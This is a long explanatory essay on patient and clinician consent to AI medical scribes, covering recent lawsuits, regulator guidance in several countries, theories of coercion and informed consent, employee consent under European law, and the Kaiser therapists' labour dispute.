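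A class action complaint in Pennsylvania argues that health-care providers' use of AI violates the state's wiretapping law. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, described it as recently filed on 5 November. The case involves Allegheny Health Network, its parent company Highmark Health, and Abridge. Pennsylvania requires all parties to consent to a recording, so whether patients agreed is likely to be central.

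The suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio concerns later use of recordings as well as the recording itself. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reported on 29 November that the main plaintiff, a parent of two patients whose care included mental health services, claims nobody told the family that the scribe was on. The plaintiff also alleges that Abridge used recordings to improve its products and that the hospital did not properly get parents' consent for this. The plaintiff is asking the federal court to award damages and stop the hospital from using the scribe. The hospital "strongly" disputes the allegations. Van Alstin writes that the case has class-action status, but this normally requires a court order some time after filing, and the article doesn't cite one, so it may still be a proposed class.

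Ohio generally lets one participant record a conversation, so what happened to the recordings afterwards may matter more in Dayton than in San Diego. A parent could agree to a scribe that drafts a child's note and still object to a company learning from the child's voice. A single question about "using AI" would not let the parent answer separately for each use.

These suits suggest that express consent protects hospitals as well as patients, provided that the record of that consent is accurate. They do not show how often clinics record without asking. They are also weak evidence about whether Abridge's software is better or worse than its competitors', since health systems, rather than vendors, normally speak to patients.

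### Whether the patient can have the recording

In March 2026, an AI scribe was running during Gail Renee Raphael's last appointment with her primary care doctor, held by telehealth. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes the legal fight that began when she tried to obtain the recording. A judge in Clark County, Washington, ruled that she had no right to it. According to the American Medical Association, which had filed a brief supporting this outcome, the judge treated the audio as material for "administrative purposes", similar to a doctor's handwritten notes. The ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind courts elsewhere.

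The audio is like handwritten notes in one respect, because the doctor uses it to prepare the record and may then discard it. If every recording counted as part of the chart, clinics might have to keep the audio for years, which would increase the privacy risk. But unlike handwritten notes, the audio contains the whole conversation in the patient's own voice.

The case affects what clinicians should tell patients before they agree to be recorded, although it was about access and does not decide whether clinics need consent. A patient might reasonably assume that a recording would help them prove what was said if the note was wrong. In Washington, at least, a clinician who lets a patient believe this is getting consent based on a misunderstanding.

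### Asking a patient who has already said no

Gerke and Simon build their recommendations around a hypothetical patient, XY, who has a first appointment with Dr M and wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms. XY doesn't want audio evidence of drug use, so XY declines the scribe on a form stating that refusing won't interfere with care.

At the clinic, a medical assistant tells XY that "most patients consent" and can't explain how the visit will work without the scribe. Dr M says, "I rely on this technology to do my documentation and dictation now", and asks if XY has a specific concern. XY gives in. When Dr M later asks if XY has any other questions, XY says no, and they never discuss the drug use.

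This visit formally meets the requirement for express consent. Gerke and Simon argue that the way Dr M and the assistant frame the request makes agreement the default, so XY has to challenge a doctor's authority to refuse. XY may also fear being labelled difficult. The pressure is probably greater for patients who find medical information hard to follow, come from a culture that values deference to doctors, or have insurance that limits them to a few clinicians. The harm is also medical, because Dr M loses information that could explain the symptoms.

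Gerke and Simon recommend that health systems consider alternative workflows and monitor how well they work. Patients could watch a short video about the scribe's benefits, its privacy and security risks, and what the hospital does about them. Staff should be available afterward to answer questions. Patients should be able to read the finished notes through an online portal and learn how to ask for corrections, but clinics should not make them feel responsible for catching errors. Gerke and Simon also want health systems to measure whether scribes give doctors more time with patients.

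Most of these measures would help a patient who is unsure what a scribe does, but they would do less for XY, who understood the scribe well enough to refuse it in advance. XY needed an assistant who knew what to do next and a doctor who could still write a note. The alternative workflow is therefore the most important recommendation, but Gerke and Simon do not describe one in detail or say who would pay for the extra time.

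### Keeping the question from becoming a formula

Critics of express consent can object that a clinician who asks the same question at every appointment will soon do so by rote, and that patients will agree as automatically as they accept terms on a website. If so, express consent would add little to notice. Asking also takes time. The script in the California Telehealth Resource Center's guide has just under 90 words and takes a little over half a minute to read aloud. Cleveland Clinic's scribe saved an average of two minutes per appointment, so reading the script each time would use up more than a quarter of the time saved.

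The objection about time is a weaker argument for spoken notice, because NHS England's sample notice is longer than the Californian consent script. Clinicians using the script tell patients that the scribe is optional and that declining won't affect their care that day, then ask for permission. But the script doesn't mention an outside company or how long anyone keeps the audio. Its statement that the recording "is not used for your care beyond documentation" doesn't rule out uses unrelated to the patient's care. A clinician could recite the whole script and still leave the patient unaware of the practices that the Dayton family is suing over.

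Giving patients the information before they see the doctor would help with both time and content. Health PEI's *Resource Guide Documenting AI Scribe Consent in the Provincial EMR* (2026), written for clinics in the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island, describes a way to do this. The patient reads a printed privacy notice, returns to the desk and answers three consent questions, and staff record the answers in the chart. The patient can also say no to someone who won't have to write the note. This process works badly if the doctor then reopens the question, as Dr M did.

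Patients may be less likely to agree to recording when they are given more information, as researchers at New York University found when they told patients about data storage and corporate involvement. Supporters of express consent see this as a reason to give the full explanation, though a health system that wants high use of its scribe may prefer a short one. They argue that the patients who declined after learning more would otherwise have agreed to something they did not want.

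Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, wants consent to be separate from the forms that patients sign on arrival. In EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026), she adds that patients should be able to withdraw consent, and that asking for it "once every 10 years is not enough".

Patients could also consent to recording only part of the visit. Manitoba guidance quoted by Atiku allows patients to "refuse, withdraw, or modify" their consent. XY objected to audio evidence of drug use but stated no objection to a scribe for the rest of the visit. Dr M could have offered to pause the recording for that question and typed a line about it afterwards. A patient can also agree to the recording being used for a draft note but not for training the vendor's models. For these choices to be meaningful, the software needs a working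 pause button and the vendor's contract must keep the two uses separate.

Withdrawal during the visit is the hardest of these to carry out. A patient may agree at the start and then, twenty minutes in, begin to talk about her violent partner. The Californian guide does not specify what should happen to the existing audio if she then withdraws consent. Under the Australian Commission's guidance, the clinician would delete it. If a clinic's vendor can't delete a recording on request, the clinic can promise only to stop recording.

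## Requiring the scribe as a condition of care or employment

Some people think a clinic may fairly turn away patients who refuse the scribe, because a doctor may choose to work with one and the patient may choose another doctor. Employers can similarly argue that clinicians who dislike the scribe may work elsewhere. Both arguments depend on what the patient or clinician had a right to expect before anyone mentioned a scribe, and on how good their other options are.

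### Two Australian practices

In 2025 Kobi Leins, an Australian expert who has reviewed more than 200 AI tools, booked an appointment for her child with a medical specialist. The practice asked her to agree to AI transcription, and she declined. She had already assessed the product's privacy and security in her own work, and she told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, that she would not want her child's data "anywhere near" it. The practice replied that the specialist required the software and that Leins was "welcome to seek an alternative" provider. It said the specialist had a high workload and limited time, and could no longer do timely assessments without the software. Leins got her deposit back but lost the appointment.

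In May 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist in Melbourne would not take new patients unless they agreed to an AI scribe. *Off the Record*, a discussion paper published in July by the Australian advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, quotes her registration form. The form required patients to consent to software "such as Heidi health AI/ Microsoft" for notes, letters, reports and other clinical documents. Anyone who did not want this had to ask their regular or referring doctor to refer them to another provider.

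Both practices told patients about the condition before the appointment, which is better than pressing them in the consulting room. Leins knew which product she was refusing, but the psychiatrist's form was poor disclosure because it gave two companies as examples and patients could not tell which one would process their sessions.

Digital Rights Watch also found a clinic that required patients to consent to the scribe before they could book an appointment online. Three examples don't show how common this requirement is, and patients who agree reluctantly are unlikely to contact a journalist.

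### Why a practice might insist

Doctors in private practice already decide much about how they work, such as whether to offer video appointments and how long visits last. A defender of the condition can argue that using a scribe is another such decision. A right to refuse the scribe would also let patients make the doctor write the note another way, perhaps in the evening and without pay.

A single way of writing notes may also be safer and cheaper than two. Staff learn one routine and don't have to remember which patients have refused. In a clinic that offers both, a doctor could start a recording out of habit after the patient has said no. Doctors who seldom write notes themselves may also get worse at it, so patients who decline the scribe would get worse notes. Digital Rights Watch lists this loss of skill as a risk of scribes, but a practice could use it as a reason not to switch between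 methods.

The workload argument also concerns other patients. A psychiatrist who quits because of paperwork can no longer treat anyone, and one who finishes letters sooner may be able to shorten the waiting list. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2025), from Ontario's medical regulator, the CPSO, encourages doctors to use scribes to cut routine administration. According to the workload argument, patients who decline a scribe ask everyone else on the list to wait longer, when they could see a doctor who works without one.

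These are good reasons for a practice to use a scribe but weaker reasons to turn away the few patients who decline. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and one refuses. At Cleveland Clinic's average saving of two minutes per appointment, the scribe would still save the doctor 38 minutes instead of 40. If half the patients refused, the loss of time would be large, but the practice would then have to explain why it was overriding so many of them.

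The average may not apply to psychiatry, where a first assessment can last an hour and end in a long letter. A doctor whose injury makes typing painful also has a stronger case for requiring the scribe. But either doctor could dictate a summary after the patient leaves, which would record only the doctor's voice. A practice that hasn't tried this can't easily claim that it can't offer an appointment without the scribe.

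### What Ahpra has said

According to *We need to regulate the ‘Wild West’ of medical AI scribes* (Prictor, 2026), the Australian regulator Ahpra says doctors can decline to see patients who don't agree to a scribe. Prictor, a legal scholar at the University of Melbourne, does not quote Ahpra's statement.

Ahpra's published guidance, *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, tells practitioners to consider any concerns that patients raise about AI, but it does not cover what happens if the patient still refuses. Ahpra came closest to addressing this in its reply to Information Age about the Leins case, where it said that "patients have no responsibility to consult a specific medical practitioner". It added that patients can end the relationship at any time, for any reason.

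The word "equally" suggests that Ahpra had just described a similar freedom for doctors, but Information Age does not quote that part. The article says in its own words that Australian providers may decline a patient for any reason except in an emergency, provided they help arrange the patient's ongoing care. Ahpra did not comment on whether a doctor should return to older methods of note-taking. Prictor's account is therefore plausible, but Ahpra's quoted words establish only that the patient may leave.

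The patient's freedom to leave and the doctor's freedom to decline are also unequal in practice. A doctor can usually fill the appointment if a patient leaves, but a patient who is turned away may wait months for another doctor.

Even if Ahpra allows doctors to decline these patients, the consent of those who stay may not be valid under privacy law. Digital Rights Watch calls the psychiatrist's form unlawful because the Australian Privacy Principles require consent to be informed and voluntary, and it says this consent was neither. It adds that the form asked patients to consent to several things at once and gave them no way to withdraw. This is an advocacy group's interpretation, and the paper reports no ruling by a court or regulator.

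Under the Australian privacy commissioner's guidelines, whether consent is voluntary depends partly on what alternatives a person has and how serious the consequences of refusing are. The same form could therefore be valid for a patient who has several other psychiatrists nearby and invalid for one who has no others nearby. The missing information about the company is a problem in both cases.

### When a condition becomes a threat

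Philosophers distinguish threats from offers to separate conditions that undermine consent from ordinary terms of business. In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Robert Nozick argued that a threat makes a person who refuses worse off than they would otherwise be, while an offer makes a person who accepts better off. It is difficult to decide whether "otherwise" means what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen.

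Nozick used the example of a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggested that when these baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient would prefer, so he counted this proposal as a threat.

Alan Wertheimer, in his 1987 book *Coercion*, relied more firmly on the moral baseline. In his account, one person's proposal to another is coercive if it would leave the other person worse off than they have a right to be and they have no reasonable alternative to giving in.

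Wertheimer compared two doctors who each tell a sick patient that treatment will cost $100. The first is in private practice and charges a fair price. The second works for a public health service that owes every citizen free treatment. Both patients may be equally desperate, but only the second doctor is making a threat, because the second patient already had a right to free treatment.

A patient who dislikes scribes would prefer care without a recording but would accept a recording over no care. Requiring the scribe removes the preferred option. If the patient had a right to that option, the practice is threatening to withhold something it owes. If the practice owed the patient nothing, it is offering care the patient did not have before. People who disagree about whether the requirement is coercive usually disagree about what the doctor owes, so calling it coercive can't settle the argument.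 Even if the requirement is an offer, the patient's acceptance may not be informed consent if the patient doesn't know what the offer involves.

### A city specialist, a rural clinic and an emergency room

The condition is easiest to defend when a dermatologist in a large city with a dozen competitors states it before booking, charges nothing to patients who decline, and helps them find another doctor. The dermatologist had no duty to take a new patient, who can get similar care nearby, so the proposal is an offer. A patient halfway through treatment is in a different position, because they could reasonably expect it to continue on the old terms. The Melbourne psychiatrist applied her rule to new patients, which makes it more defensible, although a patient who refused needed a new referral.

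Even in a city, patients may find it hard to compare practices. Digital Rights Watch looked for the privacy policies of 60 Australian providers it had identified as scribe users, many of them from vendors' customer pages. Only four policies explained the scribe, and 13 providers had no policy on their website. A patient would have to phone each practice and ask. Competition also protects patients less as more practices use scribes. The share of Australian general practitioners using one rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025, according to figures the group cites. Those figures cover use, not requirements, but patients who are told to go elsewhere can do so only if other practices don't adopt the same rule.

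The argument is much weaker for the only clinic in a rural area. If the next doctor is three hours away, a patient with diabetes who needs regular checks has no reasonable alternative. If the clinic treated the patient without a recording last year, the new condition also makes them worse off than they would normally expect to be. A private owner could deny having a duty to treat everyone nearby, but that position is hard to defend if the clinic takes public money to serve the area, or if its presence is the reason no other doctor has opened there.

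The clinic's best reply is that without a scribe its only doctor would leave, and then nobody would get care. If so, requiring the scribe would be an offer compared with having no clinic. But the clinic would have to show that writing notes for the few patients who refuse would drive the doctor away, since a doctor who uses the scribe for everyone else still gets most of the relief from writing notes.

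The federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) requires American hospitals to screen people who come to an emergency department and to stabilise those with an emergency. In *The General Consent Trap*, a newsletter article on hospital paperwork, Ashoo argues that a hospital therefore can't require patients to agree to a scribe before giving them emergency care. He cites no ruling about scribes, but his conclusion follows from the duty to treat patients regardless of what they sign.

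Ashoo also warns hospitals about a practical problem with including the scribe in the general consent form. That form often contains the patient's promise to pay and permission to bill an insurer. A patient who rejects the whole form because of the recording must still get emergency treatment, so the hospital may treat them without the agreement it needs for billing. He recommends offering a separate choice about the scribe and having the software disable the recording button for patients who opt out.

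EMTALA protects a patient's access to emergency care but does not itself require the hospital to switch off the scribe. State recording laws may require that where everyone in a conversation must consent to being recorded. In states where one participant's consent is enough, a hospital could in principle treat an objecting patient and record the visit anyway. EMTALA also does not cover an ordinary follow-up appointment weeks later.

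Some emergency patients can't consent because they are unconscious, delirious or very drunk. Ashoo wants hospitals to leave the scribe off for these patients unless someone with legal authority can consent, which is stricter than NHS England's best-interests rule. An American hospital that follows Ashoo's advice needs a way to document visits without the scribe, whatever its policy on refusal, so it can't argue that using the scribe for every patient is the only practical workflow.

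### Rules that protect refusal

Several Canadian organisations reject making the scribe a condition of care, mostly in advice. The Ontario Medical Association's *AI Scribe Guidance Tips* tells doctors that patients must be able to opt out of AI and recording "without impacting the health care they receive". OntarioMD gives the same advice. In Alberta, a University of Calgary consent script has the clinician promise that care "will not be affected" if the patient prefers no scribe that day.

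Ontario's advice is more workable if it means that the clinic must still see a patient who refuses the scribe and provide the same standard of care, but may explain that the visit will run differently. Taken literally, the advice is hard to follow, because a patient whose doctor types for five minutes of a fifteen-minute visit loses some of the doctor's attention. NHS England's suggestion that a refusal may leave less time to talk would also conflict with the literal reading.

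Other organisations recognise a right to refuse without explaining what happens when a patient does. CPSM's *Responsible use of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Medicine* (2024), from Manitoba's medical regulator, says that recording always requires express consent and that patients need to know they may refuse. The document is advice, not a binding standard, and its section on consent does not say that the doctor must still see a patient who refuses. Prince Edward Island's front-desk consent process also lets patients refuse. CPSO, the Ontario regulator, requires consent before recording but doesn't address refusal in its advice.

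Ontario's health privacy statute gives patients more protection. The province's privacy commissioner has said that scribes would generally require individual consent, according to Mondaq's *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines*. The statute prohibits obtaining that consent through deception or coercion. A patient turned away by an Ontario clinic for refusing a scribe could therefore raise Wertheimer's question in a legal complaint to the commissioner. The answer might depend on whether the clinic was the only one in town.

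In Australia, Digital Rights Watch wants the right to refuse written into law. When the psychiatrist's policy became public, the group called refusing to treat patients who decline a scribe "completely unacceptable" in *Regulators must step in to protect patients from AI Scribes* (2026). The group also started a petition, according to AusDoc's *Patients should have the right to refuse AI scribes ‘without retaliation’*. It also wants to prohibit anyone from drawing conclusions from the absence of a scribe. An insurer, for example, might suspect that a patient had switched it off to discuss drug use.

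A legal right to refuse the scribe would help patients who can't go elsewhere, which voluntary advice does not reliably do. It would also apply to the city dermatologist, whose requirement does much less harm. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by letting doctors dictate after the visit, or by exempting practices that find the patient a comparable appointment. The exemption would be hard to enforce because someone would have to decide whether an appointment two months later was comparable.

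### When an employer sets the condition

Employers choose most of the tools that clinicians use. A hospital with electronic records doesn't keep paper charts for one doctor who prefers them, partly because colleagues need to find the notes. It can make the same argument for a standard scribe, since it then has to check only one vendor's security and contract and can give everyone the same training. A scribe the hospital controls is also safer than one doctors install on their own phones, as the Ontario hospital learned when a former physician's scribe joined a meeting.

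The argument for requiring the scribe is stronger for clinicians than for patients, because an employer pays clinicians to work in a particular way. For an applicant with other offers, using a scribe is an ordinary term of employment. A nurse who has worked at a hospital for ten years is in a different position if the hospital adds recording to her duties and threatens to dismiss her if she refuses. She may have a right to her existing terms, and the nearest comparable job may require her to move.

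The employer also chooses the tool, while the clinician remains responsible for its mistakes. General practitioners told Digital Rights Watch that their insurers had warned them about this. The group reports that the insurers would not cover malpractice caused by a scribe's errors, but one doctor it quotes described a narrower warning, that such an error would be no defence if a patient sued. Either warning gives clinicians a reason to want a say in which product they use. Another participant, who had deliberately left some details out of notes for the patient's benefit, worried about losing control of what goes into the record. A clinician can still delete those details from a draft, but only after the software has captured them.

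CHCANYS's *Provider Consent to the Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026) is a template for community health centres in New York to ask clinicians for their consent. It says that the tool records everyone in the room and drafts notes, which the clinician must review. It also mentions help with billing codes, and possible functions well beyond a scribe's, such as analysing genetic information and drafting treatment plans. By signing, the clinician consents to the use of AI tools in "each patient encounter" at the centre.

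The form has a signature line but no box for declining. It does not cover withdrawing consent, how long the centre keeps the recordings, or whether managers may use them to rate staff. A clinician could sign it without learning what would matter most to their decision.

It also doesn't cover what happens to someone who won't sign. A centre could let that person write notes by hand, move them to work without patients, or dismiss them. Employers in New York can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, unless a contract, a union agreement or a specific law prevents it. Staff elsewhere have tried to influence the terms together, such as the mental health professionals at Kaiser in California who called for more safeguards. A clinician deciding alone whether to sign would have to ask the centre what it would do if they refused, and the centre might see them as a problem for asking.

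The recording may also be lawful without the form. New York generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, and that can be the patient. The form is probably more useful as proof that the centre informed its clinicians than as a way to find out what they want. CHCANYS itself cautions centres against asking patients for consent if they can't keep the scribe off for those who refuse. By the same reasoning, a centre that won't accommodate a clinician's refusal should call the form a notice.

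### Employee consent in European law

European regulators are sceptical of forms like this one. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent counts only if a person gives it freely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in guidelines adopted in 2020 that employees can seldom consent freely because they depend on their employer and may fear the consequences of refusing. For most data processing at work, the employer should therefore find a different legal basis.

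The Board allows for exceptions when refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and the employer may ask staff there for consent if those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming. A hospital could similarly give clinicians who decline the scribe the same posts and enough time to write their own notes. Without those arrangements, a signed form would be weak evidence of free consent.

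This doesn't give European clinicians a veto, because a private hospital could rely instead on its "legitimate interests" if it showed that it needed the recordings and that the clinicians' rights did not outweigh its reasons. A clinician could object, but the hospital could override the objection on compelling grounds, as under the UK GDPR. The hospital would probably find it easier to justify a recording that it deletes after drafting the note than one that it keeps to score a doctor's manner with patients. Under the GDPR, whether the recording is lawful therefore depends on what the employer does with the data rather than on a clinician's signature, which may protect clinicians better.

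In some European countries, employees can also negotiate as a group. German works councils, which staff elect, have a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, meaning the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce it. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides, so the council can delay a scribe and influence how it is used but may not be able to block it.

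The right to co-determination depends on whether the employer could use the technology for monitoring. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, in part because staff used their own accounts and the company could not see what they did there. The case for co-determination is stronger when a hospital runs its own scribe, since managers could see from its logs who used it and how long each visit lasted.

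A works council could accept the scribe on condition that managers never use the recordings in appraisals and that clinicians who decline it get time to write notes. An individual doctor would find it hard to win either promise. Many German hospitals fall outside this law, however, because public and church-run hospitals have their own systems of staff representation. In France, employers must consult the elected staff committee before introducing new technology, but the committee can't veto it.

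## The view that consent without a real choice justifies nothing

Some critics of scribes think asking for consent achieves nothing when the person asked can't say no. If a clinic turns away patients who decline, they argue, a patient's "yes" doesn't give the clinic moral permission to record. The clinic may have other grounds for recording, such as the "public task" that NHS organisations rely on under data protection law, but the patient's agreement isn't one of them. The same reasoning applies to a therapist who accepts the scribe to avoid discipline.

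Some people who accept this premise want patients and clinicians to refuse the scribe while they still can. Others want the law to give hospitals and vendors duties that apply no matter what anyone signs.

### Permission and paperwork

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two meanings of "informed consent". It can mean that a person intentionally authorises a proposal they understand, without being controlled by anyone else. It can also mean whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system, such as a signature on the right form. Either can occur without the other. A fifteen-year-old may understand and authorise an operation that legally needs a parent's signature, and an adult may sign forms without reading them.

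A chart entry stating that the patient consented to the scribe is evidence that the clinic followed its rules. It is much weaker evidence that the patient authorised the recording, and the clinic's moral permission to record depends on that authorisation.

Faden and Beauchamp's theory doesn't always support the critics, though. They held that coercion requires someone to make a deliberate and credible threat, so circumstances alone can't coerce. A patient with appendicitis has no realistic alternative to surgery, but her consent is still valid. The only clinic in a rural area could argue that its patients are in a similar position, since it didn't cause the shortage of doctors.

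The comparison is weak because a surgeon can't remove an appendix without operating, but a doctor can see a patient without recording her. The clinic chose to attach the recording to the appointment. Whether this wrongs the patient depends on what the clinic owed her, as in Wertheimer's example of the two doctors who charge $100. The premise is therefore most convincing in a narrower form, that a yes gives no permission to someone who took away the option of saying no and had no right to do so.

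### Why better forms would not be enough

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in "Some limits of informed consent" (2003) that consent matters mainly because it assures patients that nobody has deceived or coerced them. If a clinic pressures patients into consenting, their consent no longer provides that assurance.

O'Neill also pointed out that people consent to an act under a particular description. A patient may agree to "a tool that writes my notes" without agreeing to "a company storing my voice for 30 days", even though both describe the same recording. A longer explanation can cover more descriptions, but never all of them. O'Neill wanted patients to control how much information they receive and to be able to withdraw their consent.

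In a later book with Neil Manson, *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), O'Neill described consent as a waiver. A surgeon already has a duty not to cut people, and a patient who consents sets that duty aside for one operation. By the same reasoning, a clinic needs permission to record because it has a duty of privacy. If the patient's consent is defective, the duty of privacy still applies.

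The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog found similar problems online. In "The Pathologies of Digital Consent" (2019), they described people who agree without understanding the terms, people who agree because they would lose too much by refusing, and people, such as children, who can't legally consent. They argued that consent works best when requests are rare, the possible harm is easy to picture, and people have good reason to take each request seriously.

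Consent to surgery usually meets these conditions, but consent to a scribe often doesn't. The clinician may ask at every visit, the harm may be a data breach years later, and a patient in pain mostly wants the appointment to begin.

### Saying no while the clinic still asks

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of language models, declined when her physical therapist asked to record her with an AI scribe the office was testing, and the therapist wanted to know why. *Why you should refuse to let your doctor record you* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) gives nine reasons for refusing.

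An AI scribe sends the recording to another company, and patients may not learn how that company will use their data or be able to withdraw consent during the visit. A clinician who starts from the scribe's draft note may accept its errors, a tendency known as automation bias, and miss its omissions. Speech recognition also works less well for some accents and speech disorders, so clinicians have more to correct when they or their patients have these.

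Recording can also change what people say. Patients may hold back, and clinicians may switch to technical language so that the software picks up the terms they want in the note. Physicians told Bender and Muldowney that this leaves medical interpreters unsure whether to translate. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits with Capalongo, the Pennsylvania doctor, now speaking her examination findings aloud. Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist quoted in WNYC's *Therapists are using AI to take notes*, says that a therapy client's awareness of an AI listener "can subtly alter their disclosure".

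Bender and Muldowney's most distinctive argument is about workload. They expect health systems to use the time saved to give each clinician more patients. If most patients refused the scribe, health systems would find it harder to claim that clinicians had become more efficient, and so harder to increase clinicians' workloads. A patient's refusal would then help the clinician as well as the patient.

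This prediction has some support. A reporter in KQED's *Is AI Coming for Your Therapist's Job?* says that Kaiser Permanente wants the software to free clinicians to see more patients in a day. But more appointments could help people waiting for care, unless therapists become so rushed that the care gets worse. California fined Kaiser $50 million in 2023 over long waits for mental health appointments and other failings, according to Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*. Bender and Muldowney's argument is therefore better at explaining why clinicians might want patients to refuse than at showing that refusal benefits patients overall.

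### Writing the note as part of thinking

The last of the nine reasons is that writing the note is part of caring for the patient. Suppose a doctor is writing down why a patient's chest pain is probably muscular. She realises that she never asked whether the pain comes on with exercise, and she phones the patient. If a scribe had written a fluent paragraph about muscular pain, she might have signed it without noticing the gap.

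*Clinician as editor* (Altschuler, Huntington and colleagues, 2024) explains that much of this thinking happens in the assessment and plan, where the clinician weighs possible diagnoses and chooses tests. Huntington, a doctor trying out a scribe, found that it could miss non-verbal communication and information from his long relationships with patients.

They want health systems to recognise editing as work and to train clinicians to do it, because clinicians often need to rewrite the assessment and plan. They accept that this may use up some of the time saved. They don't conclude that clinicians should refuse scribes.

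Ursin and Salloch, in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, add that typing and reasoning are different activities. A doctor who no longer has to type may listen better and think harder about the diagnosis. Ursin and Salloch worry mainly that clinicians will no longer pull the information together, commit to a provisional view, or look for what they don't know.

The argument that writing notes helps clinicians think is therefore a better reason to limit the scribe than to reject it. A clinician could let it draft the patient's history and write the assessment herself. That would preserve the most valuable part of note-writing, though an employer that expects the full time savings might not give her time for it.

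### What Kaiser's therapists asked for

Clinicians can also resist AI together, as Kaiser's mental health staff in Northern California have tried to do. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) represents about 2,400 of them, and their contract expired on 30 September 2025. The union wants the next contract to state that AI and other new technology are meant "not to replace but to assist" therapists. Kaiser accepted this wording for its Southern California therapists in 2025 but has refused it in the north. According to NUHW's notice of a strike in March 2026, Kaiser officials said they wanted "flexibility".

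An undated bargaining update from NUHW describes a Kaiser proposal that would have given the company sole discretion over new technology, even technology that eliminated jobs. In early 2026, a Kaiser spokesperson quoted in GovTech's *Unions Urge Guardrails as AI Expands in Mental Health and Medical Care* gave a different account, saying the company's proposal would commit it to bargain if new AI changed working conditions. In a message to staff that March, Kaiser Permanente (2026) called the claim that it wanted to replace therapists with AI a "false narrative".

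In June, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff that the union had rejected its offer of a joint committee on AI, made up of managers, clinicians and union representatives. The committee could only have made recommendations, so it would have had less power than a German works council. Kaiser already has an agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 workers. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes that agreement as giving workers input at every stage of decisions about AI.

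The two sides scheduled mediation for 11 to 14 August, according to Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026). On 2 September, KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health* (2026) reported that they still had no deal and no date for their next session. A search in late 2026 found no later news of a settlement.

Scribes have been a minor issue in the formal dispute. The union called its one-day strike over changes to triage, the process of deciding how urgently patients need care and what kind. It objects that phone operators and software now do work that licensed therapists used to do. KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* reports that therapists again focused on triage, layoffs and outsourcing at a San Francisco hearing in July. The city's later resolution dealt with outsourcing, therapists'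 role in clinical decisions and referrals to AI therapy platforms. The strike notice mentions session recording only in passing. Neither the notice nor Kaiser's messages to staff describes a proposed clause on recording or on a therapist's right to refuse the scribe.

Therapists have complaints about the Abridge scribe, which Kaiser told Proof News is optional for clinicians and patients. In American Community Media's article *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker on the union's bargaining team, says managers often recommend the scribe to therapists under investigation for late notes. She considers this coercive because a therapist may have to choose between using the software and losing her job. Kaiser's emailed statement, as quoted in the article, addresses patients' consent and data storage but not this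 allegation. Marcucci-Morris was speaking for one side during a dispute, so her account doesn't establish how common the practice is, but it describes how an optional tool could become a condition of employment without a written rule.

Not all the therapists object to the scribe, either. According to the union, nearly half of Kaiser's mental health professionals in Northern California were uncomfortable with AI tools, including Abridge, in their practice. Lisa Whelan, a clinical social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic, told Proof News that Abridge's draft notes were "pretty darn good". She wanted Kaiser to destroy each recording once she had finished the note.

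### Who pays for a refusal

Patients and clinicians who refuse the scribe give up its benefits. Ursin and Salloch cite a study in which burnout among clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. That is too short to show a lasting effect, but a drop that large would matter to an exhausted doctor. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that mental health care needs AI to reduce clinicians' workload, including through ambient records that don't invade privacy too much.

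Refusing is also harder for some people than for others. Ligia Pacheco, a social worker at Kaiser, refused when her own doctor told her the scribe would be used at her appointment. The doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable afterwards, and Pacheco later changed doctors. A patient who doesn't know the system or speak the language well, or who has nobody else to see, would probably find it harder to refuse than Pacheco did. Such patients may also have the most to lose if the software misunderstands their speech.

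Another difficulty with Bender and Muldowney's plan is that a patient who refuses bears the awkwardness alone, while any limit on workloads would benefit everyone. Each patient therefore has a reason to agree and hope that others refuse.

Supporters of refusal can reply that when people who can easily say no do so, they make it easier for everyone else. A clinic that gets a few refusals every day has to train its staff to handle them and leave time for manual notes. If nobody refuses, the clinic has little reason to keep that option, and a patient who badly needs it may find it gone. This is a good argument for refusing when it would do the patient little harm, but a patient whose only doctor might react badly shouldn't be expected to refuse.

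### Duties that a signature can't remove

The alternative is to protect people whether or not they refuse, and some legal scholars would do this with a duty of loyalty. The law already imposes this duty on fiduciaries such as trustees and lawyers, who hold power over someone else's affairs. They must act for that person's benefit, avoid conflicts of interest and not profit from their position without permission. If a trustee sells the trust's house to herself, the beneficiaries can usually undo the sale even if she paid a fair price, because they shouldn't have to prove that she put their interests first.

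Doctors have some fiduciary duties too. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), John Moore sued after his doctor used cells from his removed spleen to develop a valuable cell line. The California Supreme Court held that Moore had no property claim to the cells but could sue the doctor for not disclosing his research and financial interests.

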